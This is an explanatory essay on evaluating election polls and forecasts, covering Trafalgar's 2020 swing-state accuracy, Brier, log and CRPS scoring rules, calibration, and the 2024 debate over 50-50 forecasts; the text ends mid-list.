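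Silver judged Trafalgar by the margin. In *The Death of Polling Is Greatly Exaggerated*, published in March 2021, he ranked it the second most accurate pollster of the 2020 election, with an average error of 2.6 points compared with 6.3 for pollsters in general. He added that it got less credit than it might have because it missed the winner in several close states. FiveThirtyEight had given Trafalgar a C− before the election and raised it to A− afterward. In the new ratings, which Ellis Insight reported, the ABC News/Washington Post poll had an A+ despite its Wisconsin result. The grades reflect a pollster's record over many elections, so one terrible poll has a limited effect on them.

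The most accurate pollster in Silver's ranking was AtlasIntel, a Brazilian firm that polls online. AtlasIntel reported an average error of 2.01 points, which it said was lower than that of the polling averages and the other pollsters. This was its own assessment, but its swing-state results support the claim fairly well. Its last polls in Arizona, Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin missed the margin by 2.6, 2.2, 0.8 and 1.4 points. It had Trump ahead in Arizona and Georgia, so the two most accurate pollsters of 2020 both named the wrong winner in those states.

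Even if Trafalgar's margins were good, Cahaly could still be wrong about why other polls were off. AAPOR's evidence counts against shy voters as the main cause. A pollster who moved every result a few points towards Trump would also have come closer than most in 2020, and outsiders can't tell such a shift from a real correction without a published method.

### Was Trafalgar closer?

The table compares Trafalgar's final polls in five swing states with FiveThirtyEight's final averages and with a rival poll that had the right winner. Choosing the worst rival in each state would make Trafalgar look good, so the table uses the same rival wherever possible. In the four states that Biden won, the rival is SurveyMonkey's last poll for Axios, which had him ahead in all four. In Florida, it is Susquehanna's poll, which correctly had Trump ahead.

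| State | Certified margin | Trafalgar's final poll | Trafalgar's miss | Polling average's miss | Rival poll | Rival's miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Biden +0.3 | Trump +2.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | Biden +6 | 5.7 |
| Florida | Trump +3.4 | Trump +2 | 1.4 | 5.9 | Trump +1 | 2.4 |
| Georgia | Biden +0.2 | Trump +5 | 5.2 | 1.0 | Biden +2 | 1.8 |
| Michigan | Biden +2.8 | Trump +2 | 4.8 | 5.1 | Biden +6 | 3.2 |
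| Wisconsin | Biden +0.6 | Tie | 0.6 | 7.8 | Biden +10 | 9.4 |
| Average | | | 3.0 | 4.4 | | 4.5 |

Over the five states, Trafalgar was closest by about a point and a half. But its lead comes from Florida, where it picked the right winner, and Wisconsin, where it showed a tie. In the three states where it picked the wrong winner, it missed by 4.3 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the polling averages and 3.6 for SurveyMonkey.

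Trafalgar called the wrong winner in Arizona, Georgia and Michigan. In Arizona, its margin was still closer to the result than that of SurveyMonkey, which called the right winner, but not as close as the polling average. In Georgia, its margin was much further off than both. In Michigan, it was further off than SurveyMonkey's and 0.3 points closer than the average, a difference that could come from rounding, because Trafalgar's vote shares are whole numbers.

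Its other wrong calls were in Nevada and Pennsylvania, where a poll with Trump ahead had little room to beat FiveThirtyEight's average. Biden won Nevada by 2.4 points and the average missed that margin by 2.9, so a poll with Trump ahead could have been closer only if his lead was under half a point. In Pennsylvania, his lead had to be under 2.2 points. In North Carolina, which Trump won, any Trump lead of up to 4.4 points would have beaten the average.

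Trafalgar's advantage disappears in a comparison with RealClearPolitics' averages. Those averages missed the margin by 0.6 points in Arizona, 1.2 in Georgia, 1.4 in Michigan and 6.1 in Wisconsin, or 2.3 on average. Trafalgar missed by an average of 3.4 points in the same four states and was closer only in Wisconsin. AtlasIntel missed by an average of 1.8 points, so it did beat both sets of polling averages, as it said.

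None of this contradicts Silver's ranking, which compared pollsters with each other over a larger set of polls. Individual polls are easier to beat than averages, and plenty of polls with the right winner did worse than Trafalgar's with the wrong one. CNN's last Michigan poll had Biden ahead by 12 points. Its call was right, but its miss of 9.2 was nearly twice Trafalgar's. In Georgia the pollster Swayable had Biden ahead by 10 and missed by 9.8, while Trafalgar missed by 5.2. And in Wisconsin the ABC News/Washington Post poll missed by 16.4 points, 27 times as much as Trafalgar's tie. (The same partnership's Michigan poll missed by 4.2, which was slightly better than Trafalgar's.)

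### "Tied" in every state

A small error in a swing state doesn't necessarily show forecasting skill. Someone who did no polling and called all eight states tied would have missed by the winning margin in each, for a total of 12.2 points and an average of 1.5. FiveThirtyEight's polling averages missed by 3.9 points on average.

The averages missed the margin by more than a forecast of "tied" did, both overall and in each of the eight states, including the six where they had the right winner. If a candidate wins by *m* points, "tied" misses by *m*. A forecast that has the other candidate ahead by *f* points misses by *m* + *f*, which is always more. A forecast that has the right candidate ahead beats "tied" only if the lead it shows is less than 2*m*. In Wisconsin, that limit was a Biden lead of 1.2 points. Even in Michigan, where the limit was 5.6, the average had him ahead by 7.9.

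So none of Trafalgar's wrong calls could have been closer to the result than a forecast of "tied". Of the five states in the table, Trafalgar beat "tied" only in Florida, and its Wisconsin forecast was "tied". Its average miss across the five states was 3.0 points, about double the 1.5 points that forecasting "tied" in each would have produced.

This does not make "tied" a good forecast. These eight states are on the list because people expected them to be close, and "tied" benefits from that knowledge. Elsewhere it does badly. It would have missed by almost 15 points in Pennsylvania's 2022 race for governor, where the polls understated the winner by only 3.7 points. In the 2020 national vote it would have missed by 4.5 points, the same as the average national poll, which was a very poor result for that year's polls. But in 2008 it would have missed Barack Obama's national margin by about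 7 points, while the national polls missed by an average of only 1.8. A campaign also can't use "tied" to see that Michigan is safer than Georgia.

What the objection does show is that an average error means little until one knows what error was easy to achieve. Forecasters in other fields deal with this by comparing each forecast with a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error ÷ baseline's average error)

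A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who only matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse gets a negative score.

A reasonable baseline for a swing state is its result at the previous election, which is public and can't be adjusted afterwards. As a forecast for 2020, the 2016 margins would have missed by 2.5 points on average in the eight states. That is a smaller error than FiveThirtyEight's averages had, although the 2016 results matched fewer of the 2020 winners.

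Trafalgar's skill in the five states in the table depends heavily on the baseline. It scores a respectable 0.33 against FiveThirtyEight's averages, but only about 0.06 against the 2016 results used as a forecast, which missed by 3.1 points in those states. It scores roughly −1 against a forecast of a tie in each state.

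## Judging a forecast by its probability

FiveThirtyEight's last forecast of 2020 gave Biden an 89% chance of becoming president, and The Economist's gave him 97%. Both favored the eventual winner, so they count equally in a hit rate. But a Trump victory would have been about a one-in-nine event on FiveThirtyEight's figures and a one-in-33 event on The Economist's. A score based on the probabilities reflects that difference.

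### What an 89% chance claims

It is easy to confuse a chance of winning with a share of the vote. A candidate with 60% of the vote has won by a landslide, but one with a 60% chance of winning is in a nearly tied race, as Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, point out. (Andrew Gelman is a statistician who helped build The Economist's model.)

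A model calculates a candidate's chance of winning from his expected vote share and the uncertainty around it. In September 2020 The Economist's model expected Biden to get 54% of the votes cast for the two main candidates, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If he needed 51.7% of those votes to win the electoral college, his chance of winning was Φ((54 − 51.7)/2) = Φ(1.15), or about 87%. Lowering his expected share by half a point reduces the chance to 82%. Keeping the share at 54% but widening the standard deviation to 3 points reduces it to under 80%. One percentage point of win probability corresponds to only about a tenth of a point of vote share, and no poll is that precise, so the decimal in FiveThirtyEight's figure of 89.2% means very little.

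If a forecaster gives many events an 89% chance and the figure is right, about 89% of them happen and 11% do not. When Silver announced the final number, he reminded readers that "10% chances happen," according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden loses ‘clearly favored’ rating from Nate Silver’s FiveThirtyEight at last minute* (2020).

The 89% forecast allowed for either result, so Biden's victory did not confirm it and a Trump victory would not have refuted it. A single election can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. A result can still be evidence against other forecasts. When something happens that a forecaster gave a 1% chance, either a one-in-a-hundred event has occurred or the 1% was wrong, and the second is usually easier to believe.

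### The Brier score and the log score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*q* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *q* is the stated probability of an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

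Squaring the error heavily penalizes misplaced confidence. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance scores 0.09 if the candidate wins and 0.49 if the candidate loses. At 80%, the scores are 0.04 and 0.64. BuzzFeed News' *Here's How We're Going To Grade The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) used these penalties to explain the choice of the Brier score. BuzzFeed News published its method before the votes came in so that nobody could accuse it of changing the criteria afterward.

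Published Brier scores use different scales. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that Glenn Brier's original 1950 formula adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it counts the error in a two-candidate race twice and gives scores from 0 to 2. Other writers put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

The *log score* looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

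log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecast's log score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and the best possible score is 0. A forecaster who gave the actual outcome 50% scores −0.69, and one who gave it 1% scores −4.61. A forecaster who gave it 0% scores minus infinity, and no later success can make up for that. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares this to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong result and can no longer play.

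The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecast is nearly certain. Suppose one forecaster gives the eventual loser a 97% chance and another gives that candidate 99.9%. Their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.94 and 1.00, but their log scores are −3.5 and −6.9.

### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score, the proof takes a few lines. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but states *q*. If the event happens, the score is (1 − *q*)², and if it does not, the score is *q*². By the forecaster's own belief, the expected score is

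*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= *p* − 2*pq* + *q*²

= *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The forecaster can't change *p*(1 − *p*), which is the uncertainty in the event itself. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. So the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states the probability they believe.

A plainer-looking score, the distance |*q* − *o*|, doesn't have this property. Its expected value is

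*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − (2*p* − 1)*q*

If *p* is above one half, this falls as *q* rises, so the forecaster does best by stating 100%. Stating 0% is best if *p* is below one half. The table shows the expected score under each rule for a forecaster who believes the chance is 70%.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
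| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Someone who scored election models by distance would be rewarding forecasters for turning every lead into a certainty.

A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster wants the best score on average. Someone who wants to finish first can gain by misstating their probabilities. MacKay, who took part in World Cup prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York, explains that a player in second or third place near the end does better to exaggerate. A player who thinks Brazil has a 55% chance might say 100%, because only a lucky gamble can still win the prize. When MacKay was leading the first tournament with a few games left, he gave more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Election forecasters face a similar temptation if most of the attention goes to whoever finishes first.

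### Scoring the 2020 forecasts

The date of each probability matters because the odds moved quickly once counting began. BloombergQuint gave FiveThirtyEight's figure as 89.2% on election day, 3 November. FOX 5 NY's *Election Forecasts* (2020) listed the final forecasts, with The Economist's at 97%.

Betting markets gave Biden a much lower chance. The British exchange Smarkets had him at 65% on 2 November, according to ABS-CBN News (2020). Betfair, also British, had him at 65% on 31 October, as Chowdhury and Saldanha (2020) reported for Reuters in *Betting markets favour Biden over Trump in U.S. presidential race*. On the prediction market PredictIt, a bet that paid a dollar if Biden won cost 68 cents, and the same bet on Trump cost 39. Those prices add up to $1.07, so the implied chance for Biden was 68/107, or about 64%. Smarkets and Betfair had Biden at 86% on the afternoon of 4 November,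 according to Fortune (2020), but much of the vote had been counted by then.

The table scores the forecasts on one event, a Biden victory, and shows what they would have scored if he had lost.

| Forecast | Chance of a Biden win | Brier score | Log score | Brier score if he had lost | Log score if he had lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 97% | 0.001 | −0.03 | 0.941 | −3.51 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 89.2% | 0.012 | −0.11 | 0.796 | −2.23 |
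| Betting markets | 65% | 0.123 | −0.43 | 0.423 | −1.05 |
| A coin flip | 50% | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.250 | −0.69 |

The log scores can be converted into winnings using Kelly betting, a rule for choosing how much to stake. If the odds are fair, a gambler who follows it ends up with their starting money multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the market's probability for it. Someone who trusted The Economist and started with $100 against a market that gave Biden a 65% chance would have had $149 after his win, or about $9 if he had lost. With FiveThirtyEight's figure, they would have had $137 after a win or $31 after a loss.

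The Economist's best score is weak evidence that its forecast was the best, because the most confident forecaster always scores best when the favourite wins. A forecast of 100% would have beaten it. If Biden's true chance was 80%, the formula above gives expected Brier scores of 0.168 for FiveThirtyEight, 0.183 for the markets and 0.189 for The Economist. The Economist's forecast would then have been the worst of the three, but it would still have scored best four times out of five. It was better than FiveThirtyEight's only if the true chance was above 93%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and nobody can observe the true chance of a single election.

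Biden's win is only slight evidence for The Economist's probability over FiveThirtyEight's. The Economist gave him a 97% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 89.2%, so his win was 97/89.2, or 1.09, times as likely on The Economist's figures. A reader who thought beforehand that one of the two probabilities was exactly right, and that each was equally likely to be the right one, should now favour The Economist's by 52 to 48.

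A few days before the election, when his model gave Biden a 96% chance of winning, Gelman wrote, "I don't fully believe our numbers either." The model had seemed overconfident when tested on past elections, other forecasters and the betting markets gave Biden a lower chance, and it did not allow for every kind of surprise. Afterwards he said that the 96% had looked overconfident even at the time, and that the result gave him another reason to question the model. It had given a 95% chance that Biden's share of the two-party vote would be between 51.6% and 57.1%, and he got 52.3%, close to the bottom of that range. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) raises a similar worry about a model that gave Biden a 97% chance in Wisconsin. Biden won the state by only 0.6 points, and the model would have scored much worse if he had lost.

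More elections would make it easier to judge forecasts by their probabilities, but holding enough of them could take decades or much longer. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, imagine a long series of elections in which the favourite's true chance is always 89%, and a perfect forecaster who always gives that probability. It takes seven elections, or 28 years, before this forecaster has a 95% chance of a better record than someone who always says 50%. Against a rival who always says 85%, it takes 2,588 years. The perfect forecaster gets a better Brier score than this rival only if favourites win more than 87% of the time, and even when the true rate is 89%, the observed rate can stay below 87% for centuries by chance.

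Gelman (2024), in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, agreed that results alone can't rank reasonable forecasts. But he thought Grimmer and colleagues had overstated their case by counting only wins and losses. Forecasters also predict margins, and checking those predictions distinguishes a good forecast from a coin flip much sooner. That seems right, although it supports scoring the margin rather than the win probability.

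### The 2016 contrast

Clinton was the favourite in 2016, but she lost. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) found that FiveThirtyEight had given Trump a 29% chance, the highest of any forecaster it graded. The Huffington Post had given him 1.7%, and Sam Wang's Princeton Election Consortium had given Clinton 99%. Betting markets had Trump at 18% on the eve of the vote, according to FiveThirtyEight.

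On the single event of Trump's win, FiveThirtyEight's Brier score was 0.504, the markets' was 0.672 and Princeton's was 0.980. The log scores were −1.24, −1.71 and −4.61. (Gelman and colleagues put Wang's figure at 98%, which would make the log score −3.91. Near certainty, one percentage point matters a lot.)

Yet Princeton had the best hit rate. Wang called 46 states and the District of Columbia correctly, while FiveThirtyEight and almost all the others got 45. His mistake was in how he combined the states. If polling errors in different states were unrelated, Clinton could have lost a few states she was expected to win and still been elected, because she would probably have won the others. But the errors were mostly in the same direction. Wang admitted afterwards that he had misjudged the size of this shared error "by a factor of five". FiveThirtyEight had allowed for a larger shared error,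 which is why it gave Clinton a lower chance of winning with much the same polls.

The 2016 result is better evidence than the 2020 result, because a 99% forecast that fails is much more surprising than a 97% forecast that succeeds. FiveThirtyEight had given Trump 29 times the chance of winning that Princeton had. There was also reason to distrust the 99% regardless of the result, because it depended on an assumption about shared error that Silver had disputed before the vote.

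FiveThirtyEight's 29% chance for Trump in 2016 may not have been the right number. A 50% forecast would have scored better that year. Over 2016 and 2020 together, FiveThirtyEight's average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.250 for a 50% forecast. Its average log score is −0.68, slightly better than the −0.69 for a 50% forecast. With only two elections, whether FiveThirtyEight beats a 50% forecast depends on the scoring rule.

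### Calibration and discrimination

With more forecasts, one can check whether the probabilities match what happened. A forecaster has good *calibration* if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time and events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

Besides being calibrated, a useful forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, call this *discrimination*. Where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

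The Brier score combines the two. To separate them, sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability *q*. Let *f* be the share of all the events that happened, and *g* the share that happened within a group. Then:

Brier score = base uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

- **Base uncertainty** is *f*(1 − *f*). It depends on the events and is the same for every forecaster.
- **Discrimination** is the average of (*g* − *f*)², and higher is better.
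- **Miscalibration** is the average of (*q* − *g*)², and lower is better.

The averages count every forecast once, so larger groups weigh more.

In a hypothetical set of ten races, the Democrat wins four of the first five and one of the last five. That is half of the races, so the base uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table shows how four forecasters would score if each gave one probability of a Democratic win for the first five races and one for the last five.

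| First five races | Last five races | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The Democrat won 80% of the races where the forecaster who said 90% and 30% had said 90%, and 20% of the races where that forecaster had said 30%. Each stated probability was 10 points too high, so miscalibration is 0.1² = 0.01. Each group's result was 30 points from the overall 50%, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is therefore 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.17. Scoring the ten races one by one gives the same answer.

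The forecaster who said 100% and 0% sorted the races as well as the one who said 80% and 20%, but scored 0.04 worse because of overconfidence. Two of those ten certain forecasts were wrong, so the log score would be minus infinity. The forecaster who said 50% every time was perfectly calibrated but came last.

Brier scores from different elections are not comparable, because base uncertainty depends on the events being forecast. If one event in ten happens, base uncertainty is only 0.09, so a forecaster who always says 10% will score better than a good forecaster who works on toss-ups. BuzzFeed News found that even the best state forecasts of 2016 scored worse than any prominent forecast of 2012. It noted that 2012 had produced far fewer surprises, so the gap doesn't show that forecasters had got worse.

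Checking calibration also takes many events. Gelman and colleagues consider ten independent events, each of which a forecaster gives a 70% chance. The standard error of the success rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/10), or about 14 percentage points, so anything from five to nine successes is consistent with good calibration. This is a weak test, because if the true chance of each event were only 50%, the number of successes would still fall in that range about 62% of the time.

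In 2019, FiveThirtyEight published a check of its own record, based on hundreds of thousands of political forecasts. Events it had given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and events it had given an 80% chance happened 88% of the time, which suggests that the site was too cautious. Gelman and colleagues think such caution makes sense for a forecaster's reputation, since a bold forecast may hurt it more by failing than it can help by succeeding. But the site counted the same races again each day it updated their forecasts, and the races came from only a few election years, so the record provides much less evidence than the number of forecasts implies.

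Good calibration also doesn't prove that forecasters stated what they believed, as *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes. The person who said 50% for all ten races may have known which five the Democrat was likely to win.

### Is a 50–50 forecast empty?

In 2024 the best-known models ended at or near 50–50. Nate Silver's forecast was almost exactly even, FiveThirtyEight gave Harris a 50% chance, and The Economist gave her 56%, according to Salon's *Nate Silver's final forecast* (2024). Trump then won all seven swing states.

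A 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins, because 0.5 and −0.5 have the same square. It doesn't pick a winner, so a hit rate can't count it as right or wrong. MacKay describes someone who always forecasts 50% as a forecaster for whom luck does not exist. Critics see a 50% forecast as a way to avoid being wrong. Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby wrote that 2024 was "the year the election forecasters gave up". They complained that the race "was supposed to be razor thin", and that forecasters should have been able to foresee a sweep of the swing states.

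Gelman replied in March 2025 that a 50–50 forecast is still an estimate. Bookmakers sometimes give two teams even odds because they judge them equally good, and the National Weather Service is still making a forecast when it gives a 50% chance of rain.

He also argued that the critics had wrongly taken an uncertain winner to mean a close result. The forecasters had not known which way the polls would miss, but Silver had warned before the election that an ordinary polling error could give either candidate all seven swing states. Morris, who then ran FiveThirtyEight's forecast, worked out both cases on 30 October. If the polls missed as they had in 2020, Trump would win all seven states and 312 electors. If they overstated Trump by 4 points everywhere, Harris would win all seven and 319 electors. Trump won all seven, with 312 electors.

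Gelman added that the election really was close. Trump won the national vote by less than 2 points, and a shift of 2 points would have changed the winner. The polls were off by about 2 points, which was not unusual.

Gelman's reply holds up well against the charge that the forecasters expected a very close result, but it is a weaker defence of the 50% probability itself. Someone who had studied every poll and someone who had studied none could both have said 50%, and both would have scored 0.25. Their forecasts for other races would distinguish them. A good model gives the favourite in a lopsided race a high probability, while a person who always says 50% would have called Ronald Reagan's 1984 landslide a toss-up.

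Forecasters also had reason to depart from even odds in 2024. Harry Crane added party registration and early voting to the polls and made Trump about a 2-to-1 favourite. His forecast had a Brier score of 0.11, compared with 0.25 for an even forecast and 0.31 for The Economist's. Crane gave Trump's win a probability only a third higher than an even forecast did, so the result is weak evidence that his method was better. But it does suggest that the polls left out some useful information.

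## When the wrong call is the better forecast

A forecast that names the wrong winner can be closer to the actual margin than one that names the right winner, but only if the race is close enough. A short formula gives the largest margin at which this can happen.

### The rule for a narrow miss

Suppose that one forecaster has the eventual winner ahead by *a* points, another has the winner behind by *b* points, and the winner's actual margin is *m*. The second forecaster's miss is *m* + *b*, because the forecast and the result are on opposite sides of zero. If the first forecaster overstated the lead, their miss is *a* − *m*. The second forecaster is therefore closer when *m* + *b* is less than *a* − *m*, or

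*m* < (*a* − *b*)/2

The right-hand side is the point halfway between the two forecasts. (If the first forecaster understated the lead, they missed by less than *m* and the second missed by more, so the wrong call can't be closer.)

The halfway point between SurveyMonkey's and Trafalgar's 2020 margins was Biden +1.75 in Arizona, Biden +2 in Michigan and Trump +1.5 in Georgia. Biden's winning margin was below the halfway point in Arizona, so Trafalgar was closer there, but above it in Michigan, so SurveyMonkey was closer. In Georgia, SurveyMonkey would have been closer however narrowly Biden won.

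The rule also implies that the first forecaster does worse when they predict a lead above 2*m* + *b*. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes a final forecast for 2024 that had Harris winning the national vote 49% to 48%. Trump won it by about 1.5 points, so that forecast missed the margin by about 2.5 points. Anyone who predicted a Trump lead of more than 4 points named the right winner but missed the margin by more.

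### Two forecasters and a narrow win

The wrong call can also be the better forecast when forecasters state their uncertainty. In an invented example, forecaster A expects Biden to win a state by 8 points and forecaster B expects Trump to win it by 1. Both describe their uncertainty with a bell curve with a standard deviation, or *spread*, of 4 points. Biden wins by 0.6.

A gave Biden a 98% chance of winning (Φ(8/4)), and B gave him 40% (Φ(−1/4)). A scores far better on the winner, with a Brier score of 0.001 against B's 0.358 and a log score of −0.02 against −0.91.

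To score the margin instead, one can compare how much probability each forecaster put near the actual result. The *probability density* at a margin is the height of the forecaster's curve there, or roughly the probability per point of margin. For a bell curve centred on *μ* with spread *s*, the density at the result *y* is

*f*(*y*) = φ((*y* − *μ*)/*s*)/*s*

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. A's curve has a density of 0.018 at Biden +0.6 and B's has 0.092. So A gave about a 1.8% chance to a result within half a point of the actual one, and B gave about 9.2%. B comes out ahead by about 5 to 1. Taking logarithms gives log scores for the margin of −4.02 for A and −2.39 for B, where higher is again better.

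B's advantage on the margin already takes the wrong call into account. Biden's victory was 98/40, or about 2.4, times as likely on A's forecast as on B's. But A forecast a comfortable victory, so given that Biden won, a margin near 0.6 was about 12.4 times as likely on B's forecast as on A's. Dividing 12.4 by 2.4 gives the overall 5 to 1 in B's favour. Suppose a reader starts with no preference between the forecasts and assumes that one of them is exactly right. After hearing only who won, the reader should give A a 71% chance of being the right one and B 29%. After also hearing the margin, the reader should give B 84% and A 16%.

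Because the spreads are equal, the forecaster whose expected margin is closer to the result always has the higher density there. The midpoint between the two expected margins is Biden +3.5. If Biden wins by less than that, A scores better on the winner and B scores better on the margin. A scores better on both if Biden wins by more, and B does if Trump wins. A split verdict is plausible under both forecasts, since A's gave it an 11% chance and B's gave it 27%.

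### Scoring the whole distribution

A weakness of scoring by density is that it gives no credit for probability placed near the result but not on it. Madeka (2017), in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes*, imagines two forecasters, one certain that a candidate will get 226 electoral votes and the other certain of 538. The candidate gets 227. Both forecasters gave 227 zero probability, so a score based only on the probability of the actual result rates them equally, although one missed by 1 vote and the other by 311.

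The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, does take nearness into account. It asks a yes-or-no question at every possible threshold *x*: will the margin be *x* or less? It works out the Brier score for each answer and adds them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − **1**{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the margin will be *x* or less. The term **1**{*y* ≤ *x*} is 1 if the actual margin *y* was *x* or less, and 0 otherwise. The score is in percentage points, and lower is better. Like the Brier and log scores, it is a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that meteorologists use the score more than any other for quantities that can take any value.

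At a threshold of zero, the question is whether Biden will fail to win. A gave that a 2% chance and B gave it 60%, which produces the same Brier scores as before, 0.001 and 0.358. At a threshold of 5, the question is whether Biden's margin will be 5 points or less, which it was. A gave that a 23% chance and B gave it 93%, so their Brier scores are 0.60 and 0.004.

A scores better than B at every threshold below 0.6 and worse at every threshold above it. Below 0.6, the scores add up to almost 0 for A and 1.0 for B. Above 0.6, they add up to 5.2 for A and 0.2 for B. The CRPS is therefore about 5.2 for A and 1.2 for B.

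Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, give an equivalent formula that is easier to picture:

CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|

*X* and *X*′ are two simulated results drawn at random from the forecaster's distribution, and E means the average over many draws. The first term is the average distance between a simulated result and the actual one, which is 7.5 points for A and 3.4 for B. The second is half the average distance between two simulated results, which is 2.3 points for both because their spreads are equal. If a forecaster gives a single number with no uncertainty, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, which would be 7.4 for A and 1.6 for B.

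When the forecast is a bell curve, the formula becomes

CRPS = *s* × [*z*(2Φ(*z*) − 1) + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π], with *z* = (*y* − *μ*)/*s*

The table applies the three scores to several possible results, with the forecasts unchanged.

| Result | Brier score, A | Brier score, B | Density at the result | CRPS, A | CRPS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump +0.1 | 0.955 | 0.161 | 7.6 to 1 for B | 5.9 | 1.0 |
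| Biden +0.1 | 0.001 | 0.358 | 6.8 to 1 for B | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| Biden +0.6 | 0.001 | 0.358 | 5.1 to 1 for B | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| Biden +3.5 | 0.001 | 0.358 | Equal | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Biden +8 | 0.001 | 0.358 | 12.6 to 1 for A | 0.9 | 6.8 |

If the result moves from Trump +0.1 to Biden +0.1, A's Brier score goes from terrible to nearly perfect, while the density and the CRPS hardly change. The Brier scores then stay the same for any larger Biden win. The Brier score of the 2020 model that gave Biden a 97% chance of winning Wisconsin could have jumped in the same way.

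### What a record of winners leaves out

Statisticians can measure how much evidence is lost by recording only which candidate each poll had ahead. Suppose a pollster's errors follow a bell curve with a known standard deviation, and we want to estimate the average error, or lean. The best method is to average the errors on the margin. We can also estimate the lean from the share of polls that had each candidate ahead, but less precisely. For example, if 84% of many polls of a race have Biden ahead, the average poll must have him ahead by about one standard deviation. Subtracting his actual margin gives the lean.

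Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, worked out the cost of such a record. They were thinking of sensors that can send only a single yes or no per measurement, but a call is the same kind of signal. The share of the information that it keeps is

φ(*z*)² / [Φ(*z*)(1 − Φ(*z*))]

where *z* is the poll's expected margin divided by its spread. "Information" has an exact meaning here. If calls keep half of it, estimating the lean equally well takes twice as many polls.

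| Expected margin | Information kept by the call | Calls needed to match 100 margins |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 64% | 157 |
| One spread from zero | 44% | 228 |
| Two spreads from zero | 13% | 763 |
| Three spreads from zero | 1.5% | About 6,900 |

The maximum is 2/π, or about 64%. It applies when each candidate is equally likely to lead the poll, which makes the call as unpredictable as possible. At two spreads from zero, the same candidate leads in 98% of polls, so another call for that candidate adds very little information. With a spread of 4 points, 100 independent polls would give an estimate of the average error with a standard error of 0.4 points if the record included their margins. With only the calls, the standard error would be 0.5 points in the first row of the table and 1.1 in the third.

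These percentages concern only the pollster's average error. Calls can be even worse for judging the spread of the errors. When the expected margin is zero, each candidate will lead in half the polls whether the spread is 2 points or 10. A careful pollster would therefore have the same hit rate as an erratic one, and the calls would contain no information about the spread.

Grimmer and colleagues illustrate this loss with a forecaster who names the right president 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight did over the previous four elections. This forecaster would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of making more right calls than someone flipping a coin. A forecaster who was right 55% of the time would need 559 elections. Morris, whose reply appears in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, agreed with Gelman that the margin is the better test, since at FiveThirtyEight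 "we do not think of ourselves as calling elections".

### Clinton's hypothetical landslide

Scoring forecasters on win probability can also favor the one with the worse distribution when both have the right winner. Madeka imagines that Hillary Clinton had won the 2016 election in a landslide, with at least 489 of the 538 electoral votes. Silver had given her about a 70% chance of winning. Madeka puts Wang's figure at over 99.999%, though BuzzFeed News graded him on 99%. With either figure, Wang's Brier score would have been nearly perfect, compared with 0.09 for Silver, and the log score would also have ranked Wang first.

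Both forecasters published histograms of the electoral votes they thought Clinton might get, and Silver's gave a landslide a higher probability than Wang's did. Silver allowed for a larger shared error, and because that error could have gone either way, it raised the chance of a Clinton landslide as well as the chance of a Trump win.

Suppose that forecasters C and D both expect a candidate to win by 4 points, but C's forecast has a standard deviation of 2 points and D's has one of 8. C gives the candidate a 98% chance of winning, and D gives 69%. The candidate then wins by 18 points.

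- **On the winner,** C is better, with a Brier score of 0.001 to D's 0.095.
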